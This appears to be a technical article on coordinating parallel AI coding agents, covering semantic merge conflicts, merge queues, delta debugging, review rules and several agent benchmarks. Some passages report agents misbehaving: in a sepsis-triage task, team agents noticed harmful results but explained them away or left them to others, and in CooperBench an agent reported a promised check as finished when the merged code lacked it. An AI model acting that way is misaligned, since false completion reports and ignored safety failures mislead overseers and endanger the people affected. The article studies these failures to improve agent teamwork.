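The contract check in *AECP* compares each component with that component's own record, so it misses faults that no single component contains. Suppose the web shop's catalogue and billing components both check whether an item is in stock. The agents working on them notice the duplicate at about the same time. Each agent deletes its own component's check because the other component has one, which leaves the shop with no stock check.

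| Version | Check in the catalogue | Check in billing | Order for a sold-out mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Catalogue agent's branch | No | Yes | Refused |
| Billing agent's branch | Yes | No | Refused |
| Merged | No | No | Accepted |

Each agent can test with the real components instead of mocks, order a sold-out mug on its own branch, and see the shop refuse the order. Neither agent changes a name, parameter or type. The fault exists only in the merged version, so somebody has to run or analyse that version to find it.

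### Comparing four versions of a program

Horwitz, Prins and Reps defined such conflicts in 1989. According to the summary in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023), two sets of changes conflict if the merged program does not satisfy both specifications the changes were meant to satisfy. The shop meets this definition because both agents meant it to keep refusing sold-out items, but the merged version accepts them.

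A tool can rarely apply this definition directly, because few changes come with a written specification. The 1989 method instead analysed the program to work out which statements affect which results. It then found the results each version had changed and accepted a merge only if the merged program preserved both sets of changes. The method handled only a very small programming language.

Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018) turned the idea into conditions that a program can try to prove. For every input x and each output:

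- if left(x) ≠ base(x), then merge(x) = left(x);
- if right(x) ≠ base(x), then merge(x) = right(x);
- if all three agree, then merge(x) = base(x).

"Base" is the version before the changes, and "left" and "right" are the two branches. For the sold-out mug, base, left and right all give "refused" but the merge gives "accepted", which violates the third condition. A proof covers every input, including those nobody would think to test, but it requires an analysis that can handle the code.

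Da Silva and colleagues use tests instead of proofs. After a clean merge, their Java tool, SAM, uses existing programs to generate unit tests from the code on each branch. These tests record what the code does, so each serves as a small part of the missing specification. SAM runs them on the base, both branches and the merged version, then compares the results. If a test passes on the base and both branches but fails on the merged version, the merge has lost behavior that both developers had kept. If a test passes on one branch but fails on both the base and the merged version, the merge has lost behavior that this branch introduced.

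In 28 of 85 pairs of changes from 51 merges in open-source projects, the two changes interfered with each other. The best combination of test generators found nine of these cases, with few false alarms. Most misses occurred because the generators could not build the complicated objects needed to trigger the fault or did not check the affected result.

SAM also examines only merges in which both branches changed the same method, constructor or field. It would not examine the two stock checks, because they are in different components. In the paper's opening example, two developers each delete one of two redundant calls that tidy up spaces in a text. Those calls are in different methods, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude even this example.

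In *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM*, Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva (2025) used Code Llama 70B, a language model that is now old, to write tests for detecting semantic conflicts. Even in the best setting, only about 12% of its tests compiled. Eight configurations together found five of 29 conflicts with no false alarms, including one that every earlier generator had missed. Generating the tests took 132 hours, whereas the fastest conventional generator found six conflicts in under two hours.

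The new find also shows why a person may have to judge the result. Both branches had added different entries to the same list, and a generated test passed only if the list held exactly the 23 entries of one branch. If the merged list contains both sets of additions, both developers may be happy with it. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that no tool can settle this in general, because it depends on what the developers intended.

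Other work with language models starts from conflicts that Git has already reported. *Merge-Bench* (2026) collects 7,938 textual conflicts from public projects and compares a model's solution with the one the programmer committed, without running any tests. A model trained this way reproduced the programmer's solution exactly in 49% of cases. The sold-out mug example would not appear in such a benchmark, because Git merges the two deletions without reporting a conflict.

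### Merging before anyone asks to merge

A team can test its combined work before the official merge. Brun, Holmes, Ernst and Notkin (2011) built Crystal, a tool that merges developers' current work in the background, then builds and tests the result. Developers learn of a conflict while they still remember the change. In the open-source projects Brun et al. studied, conflicts included build and test failures as well as overlapping edits.

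Agents make this kind of early check more useful, but they also increase the computing it needs. If 80 agents have one open change each, there are 3,160 pairs of changes. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) reports a median of 0.02 seconds for a trial merge with Git, so merging all 3,160 pairs would take about a minute. Adding a ten-minute test run for each pair would take more than 500 hours of computing.

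In a sample of 715 pairs of agents' pull requests, testing only the pairs that edit a common file would have missed 79 of the 167 textual conflicts (47.3%). This happens because a pull request lists only its own edits, while Git compares everything that has changed on each branch since their last common version. If one branch started later, it also contains other people's work, which can conflict with the other branch. Subramanian and colleagues therefore recommend running a trial merge on every pair and using predictions only to decide which pairs get the resource-intensive checks first.

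They also insist on separating four questions: whether the text merges, whether the program builds, whether it passes its tests, and whether it does what it should. A "yes" to one doesn't imply a "yes" to the next. Their own experiments cover only whether the text merges.

### Merge queues

A merge queue tests changes together before they reach the main branch. Each approved change joins a line, and the queue tests it with the current main branch and all the changes ahead of it, then merges it only if the tests pass. In the shop, the billing agent's deletion might be queued behind the catalogue agent's. The queue then tests billing with the catalogue's check already gone. An order for a sold-out mug goes through when it should be refused, so the test fails and the queue rejects the billing agent's deletion. The queue catches this failure only if the test suite includes an order for a sold-out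 item.

Testing changes strictly one after another is slow. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (Jungwirth, Gruber and Fraser, 2025) reports that tests for BMW's driving software take an average of 60 minutes per change. A strict queue could merge 24 changes a day, and about 400 are waiting.

Most queues therefore test several changes at once, on the assumption that the changes ahead will pass. The queue tests change 1 on top of the main branch, change 2 on top of main plus change 1, and so on. If change 1 fails, the queue has to cancel and restart every test that included it. If each change passes with probability 0.95, the ten changes ahead of a test all pass with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. In the other 40% of cases, the queue has to repeat the test.

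Uber's queue can also prepare for failures. For three changes that might affect each other, it can test the first alone, the second with and without the first, and the third with each of the four possible combinations of the first two, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 builds. For n changes the total is 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 for ten. The system therefore has to predict which builds it will need. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it used to cancel 40% to 65% of builds before they finished, and that better predictions, including how long each build would take, cut its use of testing resources by about 53%.

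Queues can save more by testing unrelated changes separately. Uber's system identifies which parts of the program each change affects and lets changes that don't overlap proceed in parallel. This is safe only if the list of dependencies is complete. Two components that read the same database but never call each other can look unrelated and still depend on a common rule, as the price cache in the STALE benchmark did.

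Agents submit changes faster than most test systems were built to handle. Twenty agents that each submit one change every half hour produce 40 changes an hour. If the test suite takes 15 minutes, the queue needs ten simultaneous test runs at all times, even if nothing fails. Effect's *Astra vs. The Boys* describes how one contributor's agents opened 207 pull requests in three days and used up the project's quota of test machines. According to Trunk, which sells merge queues, Anthropic's product chief Mike Krieger said Anthropic had to completely redesign its merge queue because of the extra code.

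Agents may also have to share test machines. One scenario in *Worse Together* (2026) has four pull requests, each with its own agent, and one test machine that is free for 105 minutes before a release. Testing all four would take 130 minutes. The best plan is to merge three and drop the fourth, so one agent has to give up its change.

A queue that tests one change at a time can also reject good work. If one agent switches the catalogue from cents to euros and another stops billing from dividing by 100, each change fails its test alone, because a €19.99 mug is billed at €0.20 with only the first change and €1,999 with only the second. The queue rejects both, so the agents have to submit them as a single change.

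The queue software can introduce faults of its own. On April 23, 2026, GitHub's queue produced wrong merges for some groups of changes, and later merges undid earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. Comparing the final code with the version that passed the tests would show whether the queue merged something different.

Mergify, which sells merge queues, reports in *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones* that 1.9% of AI-assisted changes broke the main branch, compared with 4.4% of other changes, in a sample of 153,000 merges. The comparison does not show that AI caused the difference, since the two groups may come from different teams and projects. It also counts only failures that somebody noticed, so the sold-out mug case would count as a success unless a test covered it.

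### Which changes fail together

To save test runs, many queues combine several changes into a batch and test them once. Danjou, in *merge queues built for humans*, describes the usual way to find the cause when a batch fails, which is to split the batch until the offending change is found. This method does not work when no single change is at fault.

Suppose a batch contains four changes:

- A adds a receipt by email.
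- B deletes the stock check in the catalogue.
- C updates the shipping prices.
- D deletes the stock check in billing.

Every change passed on its own branch, but the batch accepts an order for a sold-out mug. The search can go like this:

| Combination | Sold-out mug | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | Accepted | The fault is somewhere in the batch |
| A, B | Refused | The first half is fine |
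| C, D | Refused | The second half is fine too, so the fault needs changes from both |
| B, C, D | Accepted | A is not needed |
| B, D | Accepted | C is not needed |

B and D each work alone, so the pair is the cause. The search took five test runs, out of 15 possible combinations.

Knowing which two changes conflict helps an agent repair the failure. A queue that merges A, B and C and then rejects D protects the shop, but the billing agent learns only that its change failed. Its test passes on its own branch, and the conflicting change is in a component it never touched.

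The last two rows use a rule that works for larger batches. It leaves out one change at a time and drops that change for good if the test still fails without it. After the first failure, this takes at most one run per change, so a batch of 32 needs at most 32 runs, whereas trying all pairs could take 496. The rule also finds faults that need three changes at once, a possibility that Xia and colleagues raise for larger groups of agents. The short program in UT Austin's lecture tries groups of changes, then everything outside each group, and finally all pairs, so it can miss a fault that needs three. Delta debugging, the general name for this kind of search, saves further runs by removing large groups first.

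The search works only if the test gives the same result every time, adding a change never hides the fault, and every combination builds. If C calls a function that B introduces, a combination with C but not B won't compile, and the failed build gives no information about the sold-out mug. If the batch contains two separate faults, the search finds one, and somebody has to repair it and search again.

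### One compiler as a reference for another

Carlini's compiler project used a similar search to give 16 agents separate work. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

All the agents also got stuck on the same bug when building the kernel. The build was one giant task with one result, so each agent fixed that bug and overwrote the others' fixes, and sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

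Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that was known to build the kernel correctly:

1. A script picks a random set of kernel files for the new compiler and has GCC compile the rest.
2. It checks whether the resulting kernel works.
3. If it works, the fault is not in the chosen files. If it doesn't, the script hands some of those files back to GCC and tries again.

Each agent could now narrow down a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together, although each file worked when GCC compiled the other, and finding those pairs required delta debugging.

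The method needs a trusted replacement for every part, and original and replacement parts have to work together in any combination. A new web shop has no equivalent of GCC, so the nearest substitute is the last working version of each component. The integrator takes the old shop, swaps in one new component at a time, then tries pairs of new components. That would expose the two deleted stock checks. The method is less useful when the contract between components has changed, because a new catalogue that returns prices in euros is expected to fail with an old billing component that takes cents.

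A working kernel is also a coarse test, because it can start and run with a wrongly compiled function that nothing has called yet. Carlini writes that the checks have to be nearly perfect, because the agents otherwise solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests for every commit and enforced them more strictly. New features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing features when the project reached its limits.

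### Teams that check less

An automatic test runs whenever the harness starts it, but agents that are supposed to test or review the whole system may skip this work. There is evidence that they do less of it when they work in a team.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to one agent and to a team with a project manager and eight coders. In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program can do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set of 100, and nobody else, already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost.

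Teams of agents made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one to five points with the two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

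The researchers then had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the whole program on real data, noticed harmful results, and tried to fix them. On the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than a single agent. Coders tended to stay within the module they were given. Some noticed the harmful results but explained them away or left them to someone else.

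The next table shows how much each set-up improved on the plain team, averaged over the models. The last column shows the improvement left after adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing. If these three behaviours explain an improvement, little of it should remain.

| Set-up on the sepsis task | Improvement in cases caught (points) | Remaining after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
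| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the complete system and allowed to change any file to ensure it. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, stated what the whole system had to do. It hardly changed how often agents tested, but seems to have made them more cautious within their own modules. Only the lead and document together worked reliably across models, though on the recommender they closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

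Ordinary review did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. In some versions, they told reviewers to test the effect on the whole system. In every version the reviewer approved one coder's subtask at a time, which may be part of the reason.

These results were measured over about 30 runs for most combinations of model and set-up, but they concern a choice between two goals, not mismatched interfaces. The adjustment also cannot prove that less checking caused the gap, and on the recommender the link was consistent for only one model. The findings plausibly apply to integration too, but that is an inference. In the web shop, the catalogue, billing and payments each have an owner, but nobody owns a customer's purchase as a whole. One agent could be responsible for making sure a customer can buy a mug in the merged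 shop, with a written list of the conditions that must be met and permission to repair any component.

### Approval for an exact version

Even a careful review of the whole system doesn't cover commits that an agent adds afterward, so the merged code may differ from what the reviewer approved.

*Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company MewDesign prevents this in its own development. Five automated agent loops plan, build, review, release to a test system and clean up. They work from shared records in the repository and exchange no private messages. Each approval names one commit and one permitted action. Approvals and test results become invalid as soon as the commit changes.

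In the one case the paper traces in detail, a review led to a new commit at 14:59, after the previous commit had passed its tests. The new commit invalidated the earlier approval and test results. At 15:56 the reviewing agent found that the available test results were for an earlier state of the target branch, and it stopped.

When agents work in parallel, an approval has to name both the commit under review and the version of the main branch the reviewer saw. Suppose a reviewer approves billing while `get_price` returns cents, and the catalogue then switches to euros. Billing's commit has not changed, so an approval tied to that commit alone remains valid, even though the reviewer checked billing against prices in cents.

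This strict rule requires too much repeated reviewing when many changes arrive. If BMW merged its 400 waiting changes in one day, the main branch would change every 3.6 minutes on average, and each merge would cancel the approvals of all the changes still waiting, faster than a person could review them again. A team can instead have the queue repeat the tests for every new combination and ask for a new review only when the change itself or something it depends on has changed.

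Pang and colleagues also warn of "correlated review", in which a reviewer with the same premises and context as the builder repeats the builder's conclusion. If the billing agent writes in its summary that the catalogue checks the stock, a reviewer who relies on the summary will approve the deletion, but one who opens the merged catalogue will find no such check. A reviewer running the same model as the builder can find this too, but it may share the builder's misreadings, as the joint failures that Ron and colleagues found among separately written programs suggest.

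Most of this is design advice. The paper reports that five pull requests reached the test-release stage, where three went ahead and two stopped, and it describes one episode of a changed commit. It includes no comparison with teams that work differently and does not count correlated reviews. The people who built the system also analysed it. Their warning about shared premises comes from experience and is a reasonable precaution, but its benefit has not been measured.

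### Checks that nobody wrote

Queues, searches and reviews depend on someone having thought of the right check. The best measurement of what gets missed otherwise comes from *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 581 changes for 18 real projects and arranged them in queues of 32 or 33. Some changes in each queue conflicted, some worked only as a group, and others duplicated or replaced one another. Depending on the project, 12% to 42% of these relations could be detected by hidden checks but not by the project's public tests.

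Three simple programs that merged whatever passed the public tests made at least one unsafe merge in every queue. Six language models, which could read the code and choose what to merge, did somewhat better. Of their 324 runs, 226 (70%) included at least one unsafe merge, 59 merged nothing, and 27 delivered a safe selection. Only eight found the largest safe selection.

The models almost always respected the relations they found, but they found only 35% to 58% of those that mattered, weighted by importance. When the researchers supplied the correct relations, the models' average scores for handling related changes rose from 41–67% to 78–99%. This suggests that finding the relations was much of the difficulty, although Xiong and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause. They designed the mix of relations, so the 70% figure is not an estimate for ordinary projects.

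Precise instructions help a reviewer. The review agent in Traub's AWS project had to trace the data across every boundary, and it found mismatches that way. But that instruction would not lead it to the sold-out mug failure, because the data there crosses each boundary correctly and only a check is missing.

Removing a component's behaviour to see whether any test fails is a way to check the test suite, but it has a similar gap because it covers one component at a time. In the original shop, deleting either stock check leaves every test passing, because the other check still refuses the order. Only deleting both shows whether the suite has a test for sold-out items.

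An integrator can test the merged shop without written expected results by replaying a month of real orders on the version before the changes, both branches and the merged version, then looking for orders that turn out differently only in the merged version. This can reveal a problem with an order for a sold-out mug, for example, even if nobody thought to test stock. But new features have no old results to compare with, and the replay covers only what customers did that month. If no two customers tried to buy the last mug at the same moment, the replay won't show whether any of the four versions could sell it twice.

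## Messages, isolation and merge order

Queues, replays and reviews look for faults in code that agents have already written. A team can also organise the work so that fewer faults arise. Mediratta and colleagues break the organisation of parallel work into four choices. Each affects the web shop's first fault, in which billing sends cents, payments expects euros and a customer pays €1,999 for a mug:

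| Choice | Options | Effect on the price of the mug |
|---|---|---|
| When agents act | At the same time or in turn | If billing starts after payments has merged, its agent can read in the code that `charge` takes euros |
| What they see of each other's work | Separate worktrees or one shared folder | In a shared folder, the billing agent can open the unfinished payments code |
| How they communicate | Not at all, by message or through shared records | A message helps if it mentions the unit |
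| How their changes come together | A plain merge, a repair of conflicts or a merge that depends on tests | Git reports no conflict, so only a test purchase reveals the fault |

### Two agents with a message channel

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether agents that can message each other produce compatible code. The benchmark has 652 tasks in 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and each adds one feature. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features to show that they are compatible, but separate solutions often touch the same lines. The agents worked in separate containers, and each agent's messages appeared in the other's next prompt. A program then merged the two changes, and a small model resolved trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The merged code had to pass the tests for both features.

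Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. Removing the message channel made no statistically significant difference to success, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages.

The messages did reduce textual conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% of other runs. Agents in the more successful runs also named more line numbers and file paths. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents agreed on where to edit, but success also required agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use, and the task failed.

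When agents use a channel mainly to avoid overlapping edits, they prevent conflicts that Git would have reported, but silent failures can remain because Git cannot detect other mismatches between their changes.

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had said it was doing | 42% | One agent announced where it would add a list of filters, and the other worked as if that list would not exist |
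| An agent did not keep to what it had promised | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100 to 104 and reported it finished, but the merged code did not contain it |
| The agents failed to exchange information | 26% | One agent asked which approach the other preferred and got no answer |

In the second example, the partner could not check the promise because the code was on a branch it could not see. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the finished function signature or the changed lines into the message, so the partner has something to check.

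On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if every agent adds a feature, since more features have to work. If the features succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If each pair of agents carried an independent risk of failure, it would imply 32% and 10%. The measured rates lie between these predictions, so the additional boundaries between agents seem to have reduced success, but by less than the number of pairs would predict.

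### Newer models on the same tasks

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are models from 2025. Du and colleagues report more recent results on the benchmark, including runs of GPT-5.5 on all 652 tasks. One agent solved 55.5% of the tasks and two equal partners solved 50.5%, so splitting the work lowered the success rate by five percentage points instead of halving it. A team with a lead agent and a shared record of tasks solved 61.8%, more than the single agent.

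On a subset of 47 tasks, two Claude Opus 4.6 agents working together still solved half as many as one agent working alone, 13 compared with 26. Two Opus 4.6 agents solved 28 when they used the system that lets agents turn their own working rules into enforced ones.

Du and colleagues report a result of 79.1% on the full benchmark, but this leaves out 183 pairs of features that they themselves excluded as faulty while their system was running. Without exclusions, the system solved 63.0% of the 616 pairs that had a result, about the same as the GPT-5.5 team with a lead (63.5%). Some of the exclusions are easy to defend. For example, one task's description called a setting `compress` while its tests called it `compression`, the kind of naming mismatch that broke the AWS application with eight agents.

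### Eleven ways to divide two tasks

Mediratta and colleagues compared the widest range of strategies. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 35 pairs of tasks that share an interface and 50 pairs that require incompatible edits to the same code. Six combinations of harness and open-weight model worked on 70 pairs of the first kind and 85 of the second. Each table cell gives the share of pairs in which both tasks succeeded, then the number of tokens used relative to one agent doing both tasks. The open-weight figures are averages.

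| Strategy | Opus 4.8, shared interface | Opus 4.8, same code | Open-weight, shared interface | Open-weight, same code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 86% / 1.00 | 62% / 1.00 | 72% / 1.00 | 60% / 1.00 |
| One agent gives each task to a subagent | 77% / 1.18 | 58% / 1.58 | 59% / 0.55 | 46% / 0.66 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% / 1.12 | 54% / 1.18 | 71% / 0.96 | 60% / 1.06 |
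| The same, with two turns each | 80% / 1.49 | 50% / 1.88 | 70% / 1.73 | 52% / 1.95 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 57% / 1.14 | 16% / 1.17 | 53% / 1.05 | 19% / 1.02 |
| Parallel, aware of each other | 60% / 1.21 | 26% / 1.14 | 58% / 1.04 | 19% / 0.99 |
| Parallel, messages in a shared file | 63% / 1.43 | 20% / 1.42 | 66% / 1.18 | 24% / 1.30 |
| Parallel, checkpoints in a shared file | 71% / 1.43 | 22% / 1.63 | 64% / 1.30 | 27% / 1.52 |
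| Parallel, messages to an inbox | 69% / 1.32 | 30% / 1.61 | 61% / 1.18 | 23% / 1.34 |
| Parallel, checkpoints through an inbox | 77% / 1.39 | 32% / 2.23 | 64% / 1.26 | 28% / 1.50 |
| Parallel, messages and a copy of the partner's task | 83% / 1.31 | 56% / 2.74 | 71% / 1.24 | 48% / 1.59 |

At a "checkpoint", an agent had to announce each intended change and settle it with its partner before going on.

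Working in turn used the fewest tokens of any remedy, about as many as two unaware agents in parallel. With Opus 4.8, it raised success from 57% to 77% on shared interfaces and from 16% to 54% on the same code. With only 35 pairs, the rise on shared interfaces could be chance, but all six open-weight combinations improved significantly on both kinds of task. Giving each agent a second turn used more tokens without reliably raising success. The table leaves out elapsed time, although saving time is the main reason to work in parallel.

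Telling agents that a partner existed had little effect by itself. Message channels helped more when agents shared an interface than when they worked on the same code, where Opus 4.8 scored only 32% even with the best channel.

In another set-up, each agent could run the official tests for its own task, but this did not close the gap either. On the same-code pairs, 98% of each agent's solutions passed their own tests, but only 38% of pairs worked when combined. A single agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98% of pairs.

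### Messages that arrive too late

The logs of the Opus 4.8 runs show that agents left about a third of their messages unread and read only 21% to 23% before their first edit. They mostly checked for messages at the start and end of a turn, when the partner had either not written yet or already finished.

The agents' messages were usually relevant. On shared-interface tasks, 76% of conversations dealt with the interface, and 74% reached a concrete agreement on names, signatures or who would edit what. These messages were better than the vague and repetitive ones that Khatua and colleagues found in older models. But some runs failed after a correct agreement, because an agent also changed variable names or the order of imports, or because each agent left the merging to the other.

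Prompt delivery alone would probably not be enough. In CooperBench, every message went straight into the partner's next prompt, and success did not rise. (The models were older, so the two studies don't settle how a newer model would use prompt delivery.)

Agents did much better when they also had their partner's task description. With it, agents on the same-code pairs gave the disputed code a single owner in 85% of conversations, and the share of runs with a conflict fell from 67% to 18%. Runs with a single owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of conversations, though, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which amounts to using one agent.

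For the web shop, this suggests giving the billing agent a channel and also letting it read the payments agent's task. If the billing agent reads that the payments agent has to connect to a bank whose amounts are in euros, it has a reason to ask about units.

One pair of tasks from the benchmark shows how agents can benefit from just knowing about each other. The tasks involved Vuls, a program that looks up devices in databases of security flaws. One agent had to give FortiSwitch network devices a hardware identifier, and the other had to choose software identifiers based on the hardware. When they were unaware of each other, the second agent also built the hardware identifier, so keeping both changes would have listed it twice. With Opus 4.8, the combined code worked in every set-up where the agents knew about each other.

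An agreement made in conversation also does not bind agents that join later. Du and colleagues gave new teams the rules that an earlier team had developed, such as checking interface changes against the written specification. Teams without the rules passed 25.4% of test cases, teams that could read them passed 34.6%, and teams whose harness also enforced them passed 41.2%. The 6.6-point gain from enforcement is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6 points), but it is consistent with *AECP*, in which teams using records that the harness acts on outscored teams using free-form messages.

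### What repair after the merge recovers

If agents can't coordinate beforehand, someone can try to repair the result. Mediratta and colleagues measured how much a model that resolves conflicts adds to an ordinary Git merge:

| Parallel agents | Tasks | Git merge | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, unaware | Shared interface | 54% | 54% |
| Opus 4.8, unaware | Same code | 14% | 16% |
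| Opus 4.8, checkpoints through an inbox | Shared interface | 69% | 77% |
| Opus 4.8, checkpoints through an inbox | Same code | 22% | 32% |
| Open-weight, unaware | Shared interface | 44% | 52% |

None of the gains with Opus 4.8 is statistically significant. The open-weight models gained more on the same code, but their best parallel result there was 28%, compared with 60% for two agents working in turn.

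A repair model of this kind needs a merge conflict to work from. On shared-interface tasks, more than half of the parallel failures with Opus 4.8 merged cleanly, so the model would have had no conflict to repair. An integrator could instead read the merged code, run it and repair what fails, but it would need the tests and the knowledge of both tasks that a single agent would have had from the start.

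### Deletions that look like ordinary edits

When agents take turns, there is no merge and so there are no textual conflicts. The second agent sees the first one's finished code and can build on it, but it can also delete that code, and Git records the deletion as an ordinary edit.

Mediratta and colleagues counted an "overwrite" whenever an agent removed at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on the same-code tasks and 5% on shared interfaces. After an overwrite, the first agent's task passed its tests in only 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise, while the second agent's success rate hardly changed. An integrator that tests only the latest task would miss the damage to the earlier one.

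Overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when agents were shown the history of edits, which the researchers had expected to protect earlier work. The transcripts suggest this was because agents that saw who had made an edit often took it for a failed attempt at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same lines as existing behaviour and extended them. A safer hand-off would include the first task's description and tests, with those tests rerun after the second turn.

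### Isolated workers and a merge order

A team can also schedule work by its dependencies, which allows more parallel work than strict turns but less than full parallelism. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) built a system in which a manager agent draws a dependency graph of the work before any of it starts. A unit of work is ready once every unit it depends on has merged. The manager assigns ready units to "engineer" agents, each in its own worktree. An engineer writes the code, runs the relevant tests and submits a commit. If the merge causes a textual conflict, the same engineer fetches the latest main branch and resolves it. The manager then updates the graph and assigns the next unit.

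In the web shop, agents would build the catalogue and payments first, in parallel, and start billing once both had merged. The billing agent could then read the real `charge` and test with it instead of a mock. If each component takes 30 minutes, the shop takes an hour, compared with 30 minutes if everything is built in parallel. If every component depended on the one before, this order would save no time over building them one by one.

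Geng and Neubig compared the system against a single agent on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write Python libraries from a skeleton with tests. In PaperBench, they write code to reproduce a research paper, and a model grades their work. The manager had four engineers for the libraries and two for the papers.

| Model | Libraries, one agent | Libraries, team | Papers, one agent | Papers, team |
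|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 10.5 | 36.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 38.0 | 45.4 |

The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points highlighted in the paper's abstract are for MiniMax 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each benchmark. On the libraries, its team cost about four times as much as one agent and took more than twice as long. The team was slower in all six comparisons, partly because merging and testing still happened one change at a time.

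Sonnet 4.5's engineers scored lower when they shared one folder, with instructions to keep to their own files, than when they had separate worktrees. The library score fell from 59.1 to 56.1, and the paper score fell from 63.3 to 55.5, below that of one agent. Written instructions worked better for the libraries than for the papers because the libraries' existing files already suggested how to divide the work.

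Performance on the libraries improved from two engineers to four and then declined with eight. Worktrees can't prevent the manager from leaving a component unassigned. In two runs on minitorch, a machine-learning library, the team passed 34.3% of tests when the manager assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, which much of the library needs, and 8.7% when it assigned the file to nobody.

Isolation also does not prevent silent failures unless someone tests the combined code. As Geng and Neubig describe the method, engineers run tests in their own worktrees before submitting. Those tests would miss the two deleted stock checks. The libraries also came with tests that the agents had not written, which a new shop would not have.

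Stricter review helped somewhat but took more time. On eight of the libraries, teams whose manager reviewed every round passed 60.2% of tests in about 61 minutes, compared with 55.1% in 37 minutes for teams whose engineers checked their own work.

### Testing changes before choosing a combination

A merge rule can also decide which changes to leave out. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, use the example of a discount that a shop should apply exactly once. Either the pricing module or the checkout module could apply it, and a third module prints receipts and has a bug of its own. Three agents each repair one module. The program gets two penalty points if it does not apply the discount exactly once and one point for a faulty receipt:

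| Merged changes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Pricing | 1 |
| Checkout | 1 |
| Receipt | 2 |
| All three | 2 |
| Pricing and receipt | 0 |

Each change improves the program on its own. Merging all three still improves on the original, so the merge would pass a rule that requires only improvement, even though the customer now gets the discount twice.

Their method works in rounds:

1. All agents start from the same version, each on a different module.
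2. A coordinator tests each change alone against that version and drops any that does not reduce the penalty.
3. It sorts the modules into groups in which no two modules affect the same check. Within a group, the improvements add up exactly.
4. It finds the group with the largest total improvement, compares that with merging everything, and keeps the better version.
5. The next round starts from the result.

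If there are k groups, their totals add up to the whole improvement, so the rule guarantees that the best group contains at least 1/k of it. Overlapping groups can guarantee more. Suppose five modules form a ring and each shares checks with its two neighbours. Dividing them into separate groups takes three groups, which guarantees 1/3. But there are five pairs of modules that are not neighbours, and each module belongs to two of them. The totals of the five pairs therefore add up to twice the whole improvement, and the best pair contains at least 2/5 of it. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik prove that no rule that only selects among the submitted changes can guarantee more than the best such arrangement of groups.

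They tested the method with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on programs of three modules. In 11 of 28 runs, two agents produced changes that each worked alone and failed together:

| Method | 11 runs with a conflict | 17 runs without |
|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | 0 | 17 |
| Merge everything if the result improves | 1 | 17 |
| Both versions of the verified rule | 11 | 17 |
| One agent for the whole program | 11 | 17 |
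| One module after another | 11 | 15 |

In one of the conflicted runs, two agents that merged everything kept adding and removing the same step at the same time, so the program had it either twice or not at all. The number of failed checks fell from 21 to 5 and stayed there. The verified rule accepted one of the two removals, and the number of failed checks fell to zero.

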